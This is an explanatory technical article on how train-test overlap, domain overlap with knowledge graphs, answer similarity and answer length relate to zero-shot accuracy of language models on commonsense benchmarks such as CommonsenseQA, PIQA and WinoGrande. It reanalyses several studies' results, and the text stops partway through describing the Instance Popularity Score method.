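# Train-test overlap and zero-shot accuracy on commonsense benchmarks: vocabulary, answer similarity and answer length

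## Commonsense tests, zero-shot scoring and the meaning of overlap

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. It learns those probabilities from a very large body of writing, its pretraining corpus. Researchers test such models on commonsense benchmarks, sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday objects, events and people that most adults answer easily. They often do this without first training the model on the benchmark's own training questions, and the share of test questions it then answers correctly is its zero-shot accuracy.

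High zero-shot accuracy suggests that a model has general knowledge of the everyday world, but it may also mean that the test happens to resemble the model's training text. How much of the accuracy this resemblance explains depends on the form of the questions, the scoring method, and which training data the questions are compared with.

### The benchmarks

Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*, related zero-shot accuracy to several kinds of overlap on five benchmarks. Of these, CommonsenseQA has the most options per question, with five. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, had crowdworkers write its 12,247 questions around concepts from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph of statements such as "knife, used for, cutting". One question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day,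 and the options are *waterfall*, *bridge*, *valley*, *pebble* and *mountain*. ConceptNet links the first three to *river* by the same relation, so a loose association with rivers is not enough to identify the answer.

Each question in SocialIQA follows a short description of a situation and has three answer options. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues created the benchmark in *SocialIQA* (2019), starting from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph about the causes and effects of everyday events. In one item, Alex has spilled freshly prepared food all over the floor, and the options for what Alex will want to do next are to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess.

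The other three benchmarks have two options each. PIQA pairs a practical goal with two ways of reaching it, one of which fails. For making an outdoor pillow, for example, the options are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019) found in *PIQA* that in roughly 60% of the pairs, editing one or two words turns one solution into the other. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) consists of sentences with a blank and two names or nouns that might fill it. In one example, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, and the blank stands for the one who had less time to get ready for school. Replacing "less" with "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel.

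Abductive natural language inference (abductive NLI) gives the beginning and end of a short story and two guesses at what happened in between. In an example from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Carl goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. A rude cashier would explain his frustration, but the store having only corn tortillas is the better answer because it also fits what he came for.

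| Benchmark | Options | Random guessing | Humans | Best model in the original paper | Typical candidate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20% | 88.9% | 55.9% | 1.5 tokens |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 33.3% | 84.4% | 64.5% | 3.6 tokens |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% | 77.1% | 21.3 words |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94.0% | 79.1% | a name or noun |
| Abductive NLI | 2 | 50% | 91.4% | 68.9% | a sentence |

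The models in the table had first trained on the benchmark's own questions, so their scores are not zero-shot. Later work also relies heavily on HellaSwag, which gives a short passage from a video caption or a WikiHow article and four possible endings.

### What the tests are still for

Researchers now use these benchmarks mainly to compare base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The best base models score close to humans. Among the ten in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the top results are 90.0% on PIQA, 83.3% on SocialIQA, 89.6% on WinoGrande and 86.0% on HellaSwag. The SocialIQA result is about one point below the human score, and the PIQA and WinoGrande results are four or five points below. Many models also score close to one another. Eleven of the twelve base models in *Olmo 3* (2025) fall between 85.7% and 89.4% on WinoGrande. Researchers usually report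 accuracy on WinoGrande's validation questions because the test labels are not public. There are 1,267 of these questions according to *WinoWhat* (2025), so an accuracy near 87% has a sampling error of about one point, and much of the ranking among those eleven models could be chance. HellaSwag leaves slightly more room for improvement at smaller model sizes, and most of the open base models in *Think Twice* (2026) score between 75% and 81% on it. Abductive NLI now has a more specialised use, and *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) takes 400 of its questions as a conventional test of inference to the best explanation.

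Developers also use these tests to choose training data. They can train a small model on each of two corpora, see which scores higher, and use that corpus for the large model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, checked how often such small-scale comparisons predict the large-scale result, using 25 corpora and models of up to about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). HellaSwag scores varied little from one point in training to the next, but they also differed little between corpora. Fewer tests are useful when the models are very small. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that at 150 million parameters, HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande still separate one training set-up from another, whereas on CommonsenseQA the models collapse to a single majority answer.

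This second use makes overlap a practical worry. If a developer chooses a corpus because it gives the best score, and it does so only because its vocabulary happens to suit the test, the model may improve on HellaSwag and little else. Scores on these tests may not predict performance on other commonsense tasks well in any case. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran 23 models on four of these tests and on eight other tasks that call for unstated knowledge, such as tracking a person's false beliefs. Once they controlled for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no correlation between the two groups of tests remained statistically significant. With 23 models, though, they could have detected only a strong relationship.

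### How a model answers without writing

In the standard zero-shot procedure, the evaluation program chooses an answer using the model's probabilities rather than text the model writes. The program joins the question to a candidate answer, runs the model on the joined text, and records the probability of each answer token given everything before it. It multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole candidate. Each candidate gets its own run, so the model never processes the options together. HellaSwag therefore requires four runs per question, as *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The program takes the candidate with the highest probability as the model's answer.

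Because the products get very small, programs add logarithms instead. For a question x and a candidate y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the score is

log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

*A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) also divides this sum by n, so that a candidate does not score lower merely because it is long.

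In the pillow question from earlier, the prompt is "Make an outdoor pillow", and the candidates are "Blow into a tin can and tie with rubber band" and the same sentence with "trash bag" in place of "tin can". The probabilities below are invented, and each word is treated as one token for simplicity.

| Part of the answer | Tin can | Trash bag |
|---|---|---|
| "Blow into a" | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "tin" / "trash" | 0.02 | 0.01 |
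| "can" / "bag" | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| "and" | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "tie" | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "with rubber band" | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Product | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 28.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Natural logarithm | −21.7 | −19.7 |

The trash bag sentence is eight times as probable. Both probabilities are so small that the model would almost never write either sentence by itself, but only their ratio matters. The opening words cancel out because the text before them is the same in both runs. Up to and including the noun, the tin can is ahead, 0.010 to 0.008. The word "tie" reverses the order, because this imaginary model makes it ten times as likely after a trash bag as after a tin can. One could call that a trace of physical knowledge, since people tie bags but not cans.

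Suppose that another model, trained on a corpus that mentions tins far more often, gives "tin" a probability of 0.20 in the same place and agrees on everything else. The tin can's product rises tenfold to 36 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the wrong answer wins. The model's probabilities for tying bags and cans are unchanged, but the higher probability of "tin" outweighs them. On a different question, the same kind of shift could just as well have favoured the right answer. This is the simplest way the wording of training data can raise or lower a zero-shot score. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation that pretraining fits a model to the word patterns of its corpus, and likelihood scoring then picks the candidate that those patterns make least surprising. A word's frequency in the corpus is only one influence, because every probability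 in the table also depends on the words before it.

This procedure has variants. RoBERTa, one of the two model families in the 2022 study, predicts a hidden token from the text on both sides instead of reading from left to right. Zhang and colleagues therefore hide one token at a time, skipping function words such as "the", and choose the candidate whose joined text gives the smallest average error. For T5, the other family, they compare the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" after each question-answer pair. Some recent evaluations list all the options in the prompt and ask the model to choose one. The PIQA and SocialIQA figures from *Olmo Hybrid* use that format, while its WinoGrande and HellaSwag figures come from ranking candidates by likelihood. Even within likelihood scoring, Li and colleagues found that the prompt format and the exact scoring rule could shift results by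 up to 19%, so it is risky to compare scores from different papers without checking how each was calculated.

### Two kinds of training data

"Train-test overlap" can refer to a test's overlap with either of two different kinds of training text. One is the pretraining corpus, typically billions of tokens of web pages not collected with any particular test in mind. Kim and colleagues study this kind by training models from scratch on four such corpora with the same recipe and comparing the results.

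The other is adaptation data. Zhang and colleagues take pretrained models, turn statements from a combined knowledge graph into artificial multiple-choice questions, and train the models further on those questions before the zero-shot test. The unadapted model is the baseline. Both versions share a pretraining corpus, so a difference between their scores reflects the further training. The corpus may still resemble the test, but any effect of that resemblance is already part of the baseline score.

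The 2022 study measured overlap with the artificial questions used for adaptation. In several places it calls these questions "pre-training" data, which can mislead readers because the term would usually mean the general text that RoBERTa and T5 were first trained on.

Either kind of resemblance can be present in a zero-shot test, because "zero-shot" means only that the model did not train on the benchmark's own training questions. A SocialIQA result still counts as zero-shot if the model trained on thousands of questions made from ATOMIC, even though SocialIQA is also based on ATOMIC. PIQA's questions draw on ideas from instructables.com, a public website of how-to instructions, and some HellaSwag passages come from WikiHow. A pretraining corpus collected from the web may well contain pages from both sites, or many pages like them. It may even contain the test questions themselves, which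 is contamination and needs separate checks.

### A match between texts, or a feature of the question

The 2022 study uses vocabulary overlap, answer similarity and answer length, which are easy to lump together. Of these three, only vocabulary overlap compares training data with a test. It depends on both a question q and a body of training text D, so one could write it as VO(q, D).

Answer similarity, AS(q), and answer length, AL(q), depend only on the question. Similarity is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct tokens that two candidates share divided by the number of distinct tokens in both together. The two pillow answers share eight words out of twelve, which gives 0.67, and their combined length is 20. The five answers to the river question share no words and have a combined length of 5. These figures would be the same whatever data the model was pretrained on, yet a figure caption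 in the study describes all three quantities as "between the data used for pretraining and testing", as though each were a form of overlap.

Answer similarity and length can be treated as forms of overlap only if the training data also consists of questions with candidate answers, and those answers have a typical similarity and length. One can then ask how far a test question is from the typical training question. The adaptation data meets this condition. Zhang and colleagues say that the candidates for each of its questions have no words in common and are mostly short. By that standard, the river question resembles the adaptation data and the pillow question does not. A larger gain from adaptation on questions like the river question would at least be consistent with an effect of resemblance.

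A pretraining corpus has no typical answer similarity for a test question to match, because web pages do not usually come as questions with rival answers. An unadapted model was also never trained on the adaptation questions, so resemblance to them cannot explain why it does better on questions with long or similar answers. The cause may instead be how hard the questions are or how the scoring treats long answers. Since the same cause may still affect accuracy after adaptation, an adapted model's accuracy on short or dissimilar answers is weak evidence about overlap until one subtracts the unadapted model's accuracy on the same questions.

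## Domain overlap: when training data and test share a source

A benchmark has high domain overlap with a set of adaptation data if both come from the same knowledge graph. This happens easily with commonsense benchmarks, which are often built from ConceptNet or ATOMIC, because the same graphs are an obvious source of synthetic training questions. Zhang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that share a source with the adaptation data and three that do not. They concluded in their abstract that synthetic data is most effective where domain overlap is low, but their RoBERTa results suggest the opposite.

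### From a knowledge graph to practice questions

The adaptation data comes from the CommonSense Knowledge Graph (CSKG), which merges seven older resources into more than seven million statements. Zhang and colleagues used the parts from ATOMIC, ConceptNet, WordNet (a database of word meanings), Wikidata (a general database of facts) and Visual Genome (descriptions of photographs). They turned statements into questions using the method from *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* (Ma, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021). The head and relation of a statement become the question, and the tail becomes the correct answer. For example, one question begins "losing weight is for", and its correct answer is "being healthier". Its two distractors, "embedded software" and "buying things in store", are the tails of other statements with the same relation.

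Ma and colleagues drew distractors at random from other statements. The head of a distractor's original statement could not share a content word with the head in the question, and the graph could not list the distractor as a correct answer. They also dropped statements whose head and tail shared words. A distractor could still share words with the correct answer under these rules, but Zhang and colleagues describe the candidates as non-overlapping by design. Nearly all of the candidates probably don't overlap, since two short phrases picked at random from a large graph seldom share a word.

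During adaptation, the model learns to score the correct answer above the distractors. For RoBERTa, the score S of a candidate is the average log probability of the hidden words, so higher is better. If a question has n candidates and candidate y is correct, the margin loss is

L = (1/n) × Σ max(0, η − S_y + S_i), summed over every distractor i.

The margin η is 1. Suppose the correct answer scores −2.0 and the distractors score −2.5 and −4.0. The first distractor trails by 0.5, which is 0.5 short of the margin, so it adds 0.5 to the sum. The second trails by 2.0, which is more than the margin, so it adds nothing. Dividing the sum by the three candidates gives a loss of about 0.17. The loss reaches zero once the correct answer leads both distractors by at least 1. Only the differences between scores matter, both for this loss and on the test. Training with this loss could therefore improve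 a model's ability to choose between candidates even if the model learned no new facts.

Zhang and colleagues adapted RoBERTa in two sizes (125 and 355 million parameters) and T5 in three (60 million, 740 million and 2.85 billion). They used samples of 1%, 5%, 10%, 33%, 50% and 100% of the questions and chose them in seven ways. Some methods drew at random, some took equal numbers from thirteen kinds of knowledge, and some picked the questions that were hardest or easiest for a model. When T5-large trained only on the 5% of questions it was least confident about, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell to 7.7%, below the 20% expected from guessing.

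The main results use random samples, with 5% of the questions for RoBERTa and 33% for T5. Zhang and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings by their benchmark scores, which would slightly inflate the results. Each score is the average of three runs, except for the largest model, T5-3b, which had only one run because of the cost.

### Quartiles and their margin of error

Domain overlap describes a whole benchmark, while vocabulary overlap, answer similarity and answer length are measured for each question. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions in one benchmark, PIQA, by each of these three properties, split them into quartiles and calculated the accuracy in each quartile. They chose PIQA because its questions vary a good deal in these properties. A pattern found in PIQA may not hold for CommonsenseQA, where the answers are one or two words long.

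The paper refers to "test partitions", but the percentages fit quartiles of 459 and 460 questions, or 1,838 in total. That matches the roughly 2,000 questions Bisk and colleagues set aside for development, not the roughly 3,000 for testing. For each of the three properties, unadapted RoBERTa-large's correct answers across the quartiles also add up to 1,242, or 67.6%, which is its overall PIQA score. Ma and colleagues also used development sets, because the official test sets were not public, and they point out that a development set can serve as a test set if nobody has used it to tune the model.

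With so few questions per quartile, chance alone can produce sizeable differences. If the true accuracy is p in both of two quartiles of n questions, the standard error of the difference between them is

√(2p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.7 and n = 460, the standard error of the difference between two quartiles is 3.0 percentage points. By the usual 95% standard, two quartiles must therefore differ by about 5.9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold rises to nearly 8 points if the best and worst of the four quartiles are chosen after seeing the results, because that picks out the largest of six possible differences.

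Even for differences well above these thresholds, one has to subtract the unadapted model's accuracy. Unadapted RoBERTa-large already scores 27 points higher on the PIQA questions with the most similar answers than on those with the least similar.

The resulting gains have their own sampling error, which depends on how many questions change from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The study does not report that number. If a fifth of the questions changed and each quartile gained about 5 points, the gains in two quartiles would again have to differ by nearly 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error.

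### Gains on the five benchmarks

The same subtraction works for whole benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues count CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA as high-overlap tests because they come from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, and the other three as low-overlap tests. "Low" here means low overlap with these graphs. Abductive NLI has its own source, and *How Additional Knowledge can Improve Natural Language Commonsense Question Answering?* (2019) reports that 41.9% of its items had their opening, ending or both in text from that source. A BERT model with access to the text still answered some of those items wrongly.

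Adaptation data can also share a source with the test without containing the answers. Ma and colleagues kept the ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA's development and test questions out of their training set. They had no such safeguard for ConceptNet, but a model that knew only ConceptNet's links would still have to guess among three candidates in the river question.

The table gives the results for RoBERTa-large. The correction for guessing divides each gain by the difference between a perfect score and the accuracy of random guessing. The last column compares the gain with the difference in accuracy between the unadapted model and a RoBERTa-large trained on the benchmark's own questions.

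| Benchmark | Shared source | Unadapted | Adapted | Gain in points | Gain corrected for guessing | Gap to supervised model closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | ConceptNet | 45.0% | 66.4% | 21.4 | 26.8 | 64% |
| SocialIQA | ATOMIC | 47.3% | 63.6% | 16.3 | 24.5 | 56% |
| Abductive NLI | None | 65.5% | 71.5% | 6.0 | 12.0 | 30% |
| PIQA | None | 67.6% | 72.6% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43% |
| WinoGrande | None | 57.5% | 60.0% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 11% |

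Adaptation raised RoBERTa-large's average accuracy by 4.5 points on the low-overlap tests (from 63.5% to 68.0%) and by 18.9 points on the high-overlap tests (from 46.1% to 65.0%). This contradicts the abstract and the paper's conclusion that most of the improvement came on low-overlap tasks.

The claim seems to come from a different comparison, between the adapted T5-3b and the adapted RoBERTa-large. T5-3b leads by 6.7 points on the low-overlap tests and by 2.6 on the high-overlap tests. (The paper's text gives 6.5 and 1.4, which do not match its table.) But T5-3b also has eight times as many parameters, a different design, different pretraining and a larger share of the adaptation data, so its lead doesn't show where adaptation helps.

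Comparison with the unadapted T5-3b also doesn't show how much domain overlap helps. The unadapted model scores about 50% on PIQA, the same as guessing, because it hasn't learned to mark answers "true" or "false" as this test requires. Part of its gain of almost 27 points after adaptation therefore comes from learning the answer format.

Zhang and colleagues attribute T5-3b's advantage on low-overlap tests to its greater capacity. Comparisons with smaller models support this only partly. Going from T5-large to T5-3b adds about 10 points on the low-overlap tests and 7 on the high-overlap tests, as they would expect, but going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large adds less on the low-overlap tests (about 8 points) than on the high-overlap tests (about 11).

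### Number of options and starting score

The two high-overlap tests also have more answer options, five and three, while all the low-overlap tests have two. A model that starts at chance accuracy can therefore gain up to 80 points on CommonsenseQA but only 50 on PIQA. Correcting for guessing reduces the contrast, but the average gain is still 25.6 points on the high-overlap tests and 9.0 on the low-overlap tests.

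RoBERTa-large also started lower on the high-overlap tests, so it had more to gain. The last column of the table allows for this by giving the share of the gap to the supervised score that adaptation closed. Using group averages, that share was about 60% on the high-overlap tests and 25% on the low-overlap tests. The supervised score is not a strict ceiling, though, since the adapted T5-3b scores 76.7% on PIQA and the supervised T5-3b scores 76.3%. The share also varies a lot within the low-overlap group, from 11% on WinoGrande to 43% on PIQA, which is not far below SocialIQA's 56%. With only five benchmarks, the two high-overlap tests would rank highest one time in ten even if overlap made no difference.

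Results for another model show how much the starting score matters. In *QADYNAMICS*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted DeBERTa-v3-large with questions made by the method of Ma and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 68.5% on CommonsenseQA, from 50.3% to 75.4% on WinoGrande, and from 44.8% (below chance) to 79.1% on PIQA. The starting scores may be low because the model was pretrained mostly to detect words that another model had swapped in, whereas the test scores its predictions of hidden words.

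Across all five tests, DeBERTa gained 26.1 points where overlap was low and 29.4 where it was high. It closed 76% of the gap to its supervised version on the low-overlap tests and 66% on the high-overlap tests, so the order by this measure is the reverse of RoBERTa's. A gain over an unadapted model depends partly on how well the scoring method suited the unadapted model, and comparing gains across benchmarks cannot separate this from the effect of a shared source.

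### Changing the graph while keeping the test

A better comparison keeps the model and the test the same and changes only the source of the adaptation data, so the number of options and the starting score can't explain a difference in results. Ma and colleagues made one set of questions from ATOMIC and another from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata, with extra distractors from Visual Genome. RoBERTa-large scored 63.1% on SocialIQA after training on the ATOMIC set and 54.8% after training on the other. The order reversed on CommonsenseQA, with 64.2% for the ATOMIC set and 67.9% for the set that included ConceptNet. On each of the three low-overlap tests, the two scores were within a point of each other.

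The matching set therefore had an advantage of 8.3 points on SocialIQA and 3.7 on CommonsenseQA, much smaller than the total gains of 15.8 and 22.9 points. GPT-2, an older model that processes text only from left to right, also did better on SocialIQA with the ATOMIC set, by 5.5 points. On CommonsenseQA, however, it scored higher with ATOMIC (48.0%) than with the set containing ConceptNet (46.2%), so a matching source does not always give higher accuracy.

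Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*, trained RoBERTa-large separately on each of four knowledge graphs.

| Source of adaptation data | Training questions | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | Abductive NLI | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.0% | 47.3% | 65.5% | 67.6% | 57.5% |
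| ConceptNet | 363,645 | 68.5% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| ATOMIC | 534,833 | 64.0% | 63.2% | 71.6% | 72.2% | 60.5% |
| Wikidata | 42,342 | 64.7% | 53.7% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| WordNet | 256,922 | 61.4% | 53.5% | 67.2% | 71.7% | 58.9% |

ConceptNet gives the best result on CommonsenseQA, 5.1 points above the average of the other three graphs. ATOMIC gives the best result on SocialIQA, 9.3 points above the average of the others. Training set size does not explain this pattern, since Wikidata's 42,000 questions give a slightly better result on CommonsenseQA than ATOMIC's 535,000.

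Training on graphs that do not match the test also helps a great deal. Training on WordNet questions raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 16.4 points. One WordNet question is what princewood is part of (the genus *Cordia*), and knowing the answer seems unlikely to help anyone decide where to hold a cup upright to catch water.

On the two high-overlap tests, the average gain is 19.7 points with the matching graph and 12.5 with the others. On the three low-overlap tests, the average gain over all four graphs is about 3 points. The gain with the matching graph on the high-overlap tests is therefore nearly 17 points larger than the gain on the low-overlap tests, and the shared source accounts for about 7 of those points. This estimate is rough because each figure in the table comes from a single training run.

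Dividing tests into high and low overlap also hides similarities in subject matter. ATOMIC is the best of the four graphs for abductive NLI, beating the average of the others by 3.8 points, even though the benchmark was not drawn from ATOMIC. Ma and colleagues suggest that ATOMIC suits this test because both deal with people's expectations and how events unfold. In their own experiment, though, ATOMIC beat the combined set on abductive NLI by only 0.8 points.

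### Knowledge or practice at choosing

If training on questions about plant classification improves a model's answers about cups and rivers, the model must be learning something besides the facts in those questions. It may be learning to compare short answers to a question, a task that its pretraining did not include. *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* (2021) proposes a similar hypothesis, that models acquire most of the commonsense knowledge they need in pretraining and learn to express it in later training.

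Ma and colleagues tested the role of the question format. They joined each question to its correct answer, left out the distractors, and trained RoBERTa-large to fill in hidden words in the resulting sentences. This trained the model on the same true statements, but not on choosing between answers. The table shows the change in accuracy from the unadapted model, in percentage points.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | SocialIQA | Abductive NLI | PIQA | WinoGrande |
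|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, statements only | −1.2 | +6.6 | −2.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| ATOMIC, choosing between answers | +19.2 | +15.8 | +5.3 | +4.5 | +2.1 |
| Other graphs, statements only | +12.3 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Other graphs, choosing between answers | +22.9 | +7.5 | +4.5 | +4.4 | +1.9 |

Training on the statements alone helps mainly when their source matches the test's, which suggests that some of the benefit of a shared source comes from the graph's knowledge or phrasing. Accuracy falls slightly on most of the low-overlap tests and rises little or not at all on the rest. Training the model to choose between answers improves nearly every score. The effect is largest on CommonsenseQA after training on ATOMIC, where statements alone lower accuracy by 1.2 points and choosing between answers raises it by 19.2.

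However, the two kinds of training differ in more than format. Distractors also give the model information about which answers are wrong, and the margin loss trains the same comparison that the test uses. The experiment therefore cannot separate improvement in a general skill at choosing answers from adjustment to this scoring method.

The effect of sample size also suggests that much of the learning is about the task. T5-3b rises from 50% to 72% on PIQA with 1% of the adaptation questions, but reaches only 76.7% with 33 times as many. RoBERTa-large reaches 71% with 1% of the questions and 72.4% with 5%, but only 67% with all of them, slightly below the unadapted model. If PIQA accuracy depended mainly on how many facts RoBERTa took from the graph, the full set should not have given the worst result. Zhang and colleagues trained for five passes through the data, which may have fitted the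 model too closely to the artificial questions. Ma and colleagues made one pass through their full set and got 72.4%.

Many of the questions are flawed, which makes it even less likely that facts account for most of the gain. In a check by Ma and colleagues, people correctly answered only 78.0% of the ATOMIC questions and 80.7% of the others. The options for one question about what a person can do are "cost several thousand dollars", "expressing boredom" and "check snow level", all of which are possible. Five graduate students examined 100 questions for Shi and colleagues and found that 18% had the wrong answer marked as correct and 30% had a distractor that was also right.

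### Later adaptation methods

Much of the later work tries to repair or combine these questions. Kim, Kwak and colleagues trained a small add-on module for each graph and a mechanism that weights the modules for each question. In *CAR*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) added more general versions of ATOMIC events (playing a football game, for instance, also counts as a tiring event) and used these categories to avoid distractors that were likely to be true. Shi and colleagues removed easy distractors and questions with suspected errors, and got better results from a third of the data than from all of it.

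Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*, gave the model a generated image with each question. They also added training questions from two collections about real photographs, so their gain does not come from a knowledge graph alone. They chose the balance between text and image separately for each benchmark, so their results are zero-shot only in a loose sense.

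| Method | Base model | Low-overlap average | High-overlap average | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 67.9% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kim, Kwak and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 68.7% | 67.4% | 68.2% |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | 69.3% | 65.2% | 67.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | T5-3b | 74.7% | 67.6% | 71.9% |
| Wang, Fang and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 78.8% | 66.7% | 73.9% |
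| Shi and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 80.9% | 68.6% | 76.0% |
| Park and colleagues | DeBERTa-v3-large | 81.4% | 72.7% | 77.9% |

*Leros* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used graph-based questions to train a model to write a short explanation, such as "owls are birds and birds can fly". A separate model reads this explanation before answering.

With RoBERTa-large as the base, better methods have added only one or two points to the 2021 result. Changing the base model has made a larger difference, mostly on the low-overlap tests. When Wang, Fang and colleagues applied the same method to DeBERTa instead of RoBERTa, the low-overlap average rose by 9.5 points and the high-overlap average by 1.5. SocialIQA stayed at 64.0%, while WinoGrande rose from 62.0% to 78.2%. Unadapted DeBERTa does no better than guessing on WinoGrande, so its strength there appears only after adaptation. T5-3b's lead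 over RoBERTa in the 2022 study was also mostly on the low-overlap tests.

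## Vocabulary overlap measured question by question

Some questions in a benchmark use much more familiar words than others. If familiar wording raises accuracy, the effect should appear within a single benchmark, where the number of options, the format and the source stay the same. Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between familiar wording and accuracy on PIQA. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, found a large one on what appear to be the same questions. The two studies measured very different things, and both results need some correction.

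### The reciprocal-frequency measure

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in the adaptation data. If the candidate answers to a question q contain m distinct tokens, t₁ to tₘ, and f(t) is the frequency of a token, then

VO(q) = (1/m) × [1/f(t₁) + 1/f(t₂) + … + 1/f(tₘ)].

Using reciprocals gives rare tokens more weight, but it also reverses the scale. Common tokens add almost nothing to the sum, so a high value of "vocabulary overlap" means that the answers contain rare tokens and the overlap is low.

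One rare token can determine which question appears to have the less familiar vocabulary. Suppose the answers to one question contain three tokens with frequencies of 10,000, 5,000 and 2. The reciprocals are 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.5, and their mean is 0.167. If the answers to another question contain three tokens that each occur 10 times, the mean is 0.1. By this measure the first question has the less familiar vocabulary, even though two of its three tokens are at least 500 times as common as those in the other question. Raising the frequency of 10,000 to a million would still give a mean of 0.167.

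The formula also leaves out the words of the question ("Make an outdoor pillow" in the pillow example). It averages the tokens of both answers together, so the value is the same whether a rare token belongs to the right answer or the wrong one. The words shared by the two pillow answers make up two thirds of the average, although they do little to separate the answers.

The measure counts RoBERTa's tokens rather than words, so a rare word made of common pieces can seem common. For example, "princewood" might count as "prince" and "wood". The formula is undefined for a token that never occurs in the adaptation data, and the paper does not explain how it handles this case.

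### Accuracy by vocabulary quartile

The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on PIQA, in percent, before and after adaptation with 5% of the artificial questions.

| | Quartile 1 | Quartile 2 | Quartile 3 | Quartile 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 62.3 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 66.7 |
| Adapted | 68.6 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 72.6 |
| Gain in points | 6.3 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 |

Zhang and colleagues do not state whether quartile 1 has the lowest or highest values of VO. Their quartiles for answer length run from short to long, so quartile 1 here probably has the lowest values and therefore the most common tokens. If so, RoBERTa did worst on the questions with the most familiar tokens, although the authors had expected questions with more overlap to be easier. Its accuracy also dips on the questions with the least familiar tokens. They concluded that there was no clear correlation, and left open whether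 the models are insensitive to vocabulary or the measure is flawed.

Much of the pattern was there before adaptation, so the artificial questions cannot have caused that part. The unadapted model's best and worst quartiles differ by 9.0 points, and adaptation reduced the difference to 6.3. The quartiles' gains from adaptation differ by at most 4.1 points, which is within the sampling error calculated in the previous section. Combining the quartiles into halves doesn't change this, since the average gain is 4.25 points in quartiles 1 and 2 and 5.45 in quartiles 3 and 4. The data are consistent with no effect of vocabulary overlap or with an effect of a few points in either direction.

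The 9-point difference in the unadapted model is a little too large to attribute to chance, and answer length might explain it. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many. Short answers therefore tend to fall at the extremes, with a very low average if all their tokens are common and a very high one if a single token is rare, while long answers tend to fall in the middle. Unadapted RoBERTa does better on PIQA questions with long answers, so this alone could raise accuracy in the middle quartiles. This explanation is a guess, because the paper does not report answer length by vocabulary quartile.

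T5-3b shows a similar pattern after training on 33% of the artificial questions, with 70.4% in quartile 1 and between 78% and 80% in the others. After training on the full set, it scores highest in quartile 1, at 78.9%. This reversal is probably a mistake in the table. The four vocabulary quartiles in that row average 77.2%, but the four length quartiles average 75.0%, and grouping the same answers differently cannot change their average. In the other rows, the two averages match to within rounding.

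### The Instance Popularity Score

Ruzzetti and colleagues compared test questions with pretraining corpora instead of adaptation data. They needed models whose training text is public and searchable, which limited them to four fairly small ones. OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B learned from a corpus called Dolma, and Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B from one called the Pile. For tests with two options, the method works as follows:

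1. Take every run of seven consecutive tokens in an option.
2. Count how often each run occurs in the model's pretraining corpus.
3. Rank the counts for the whole test, divide them into ten classes (deciles), and give each run a popularity from 1 for the rarest to 10 for the commonest.
4. Average the popularity of all the runs in the option. This is its Instance Popularity Score (IPS).
5. Subtract the wrong option's IPS from the correct option's, and divide by the correct option's.
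6. Split the questions at the median of this last figure and compare the model's accuracy in the two halves.

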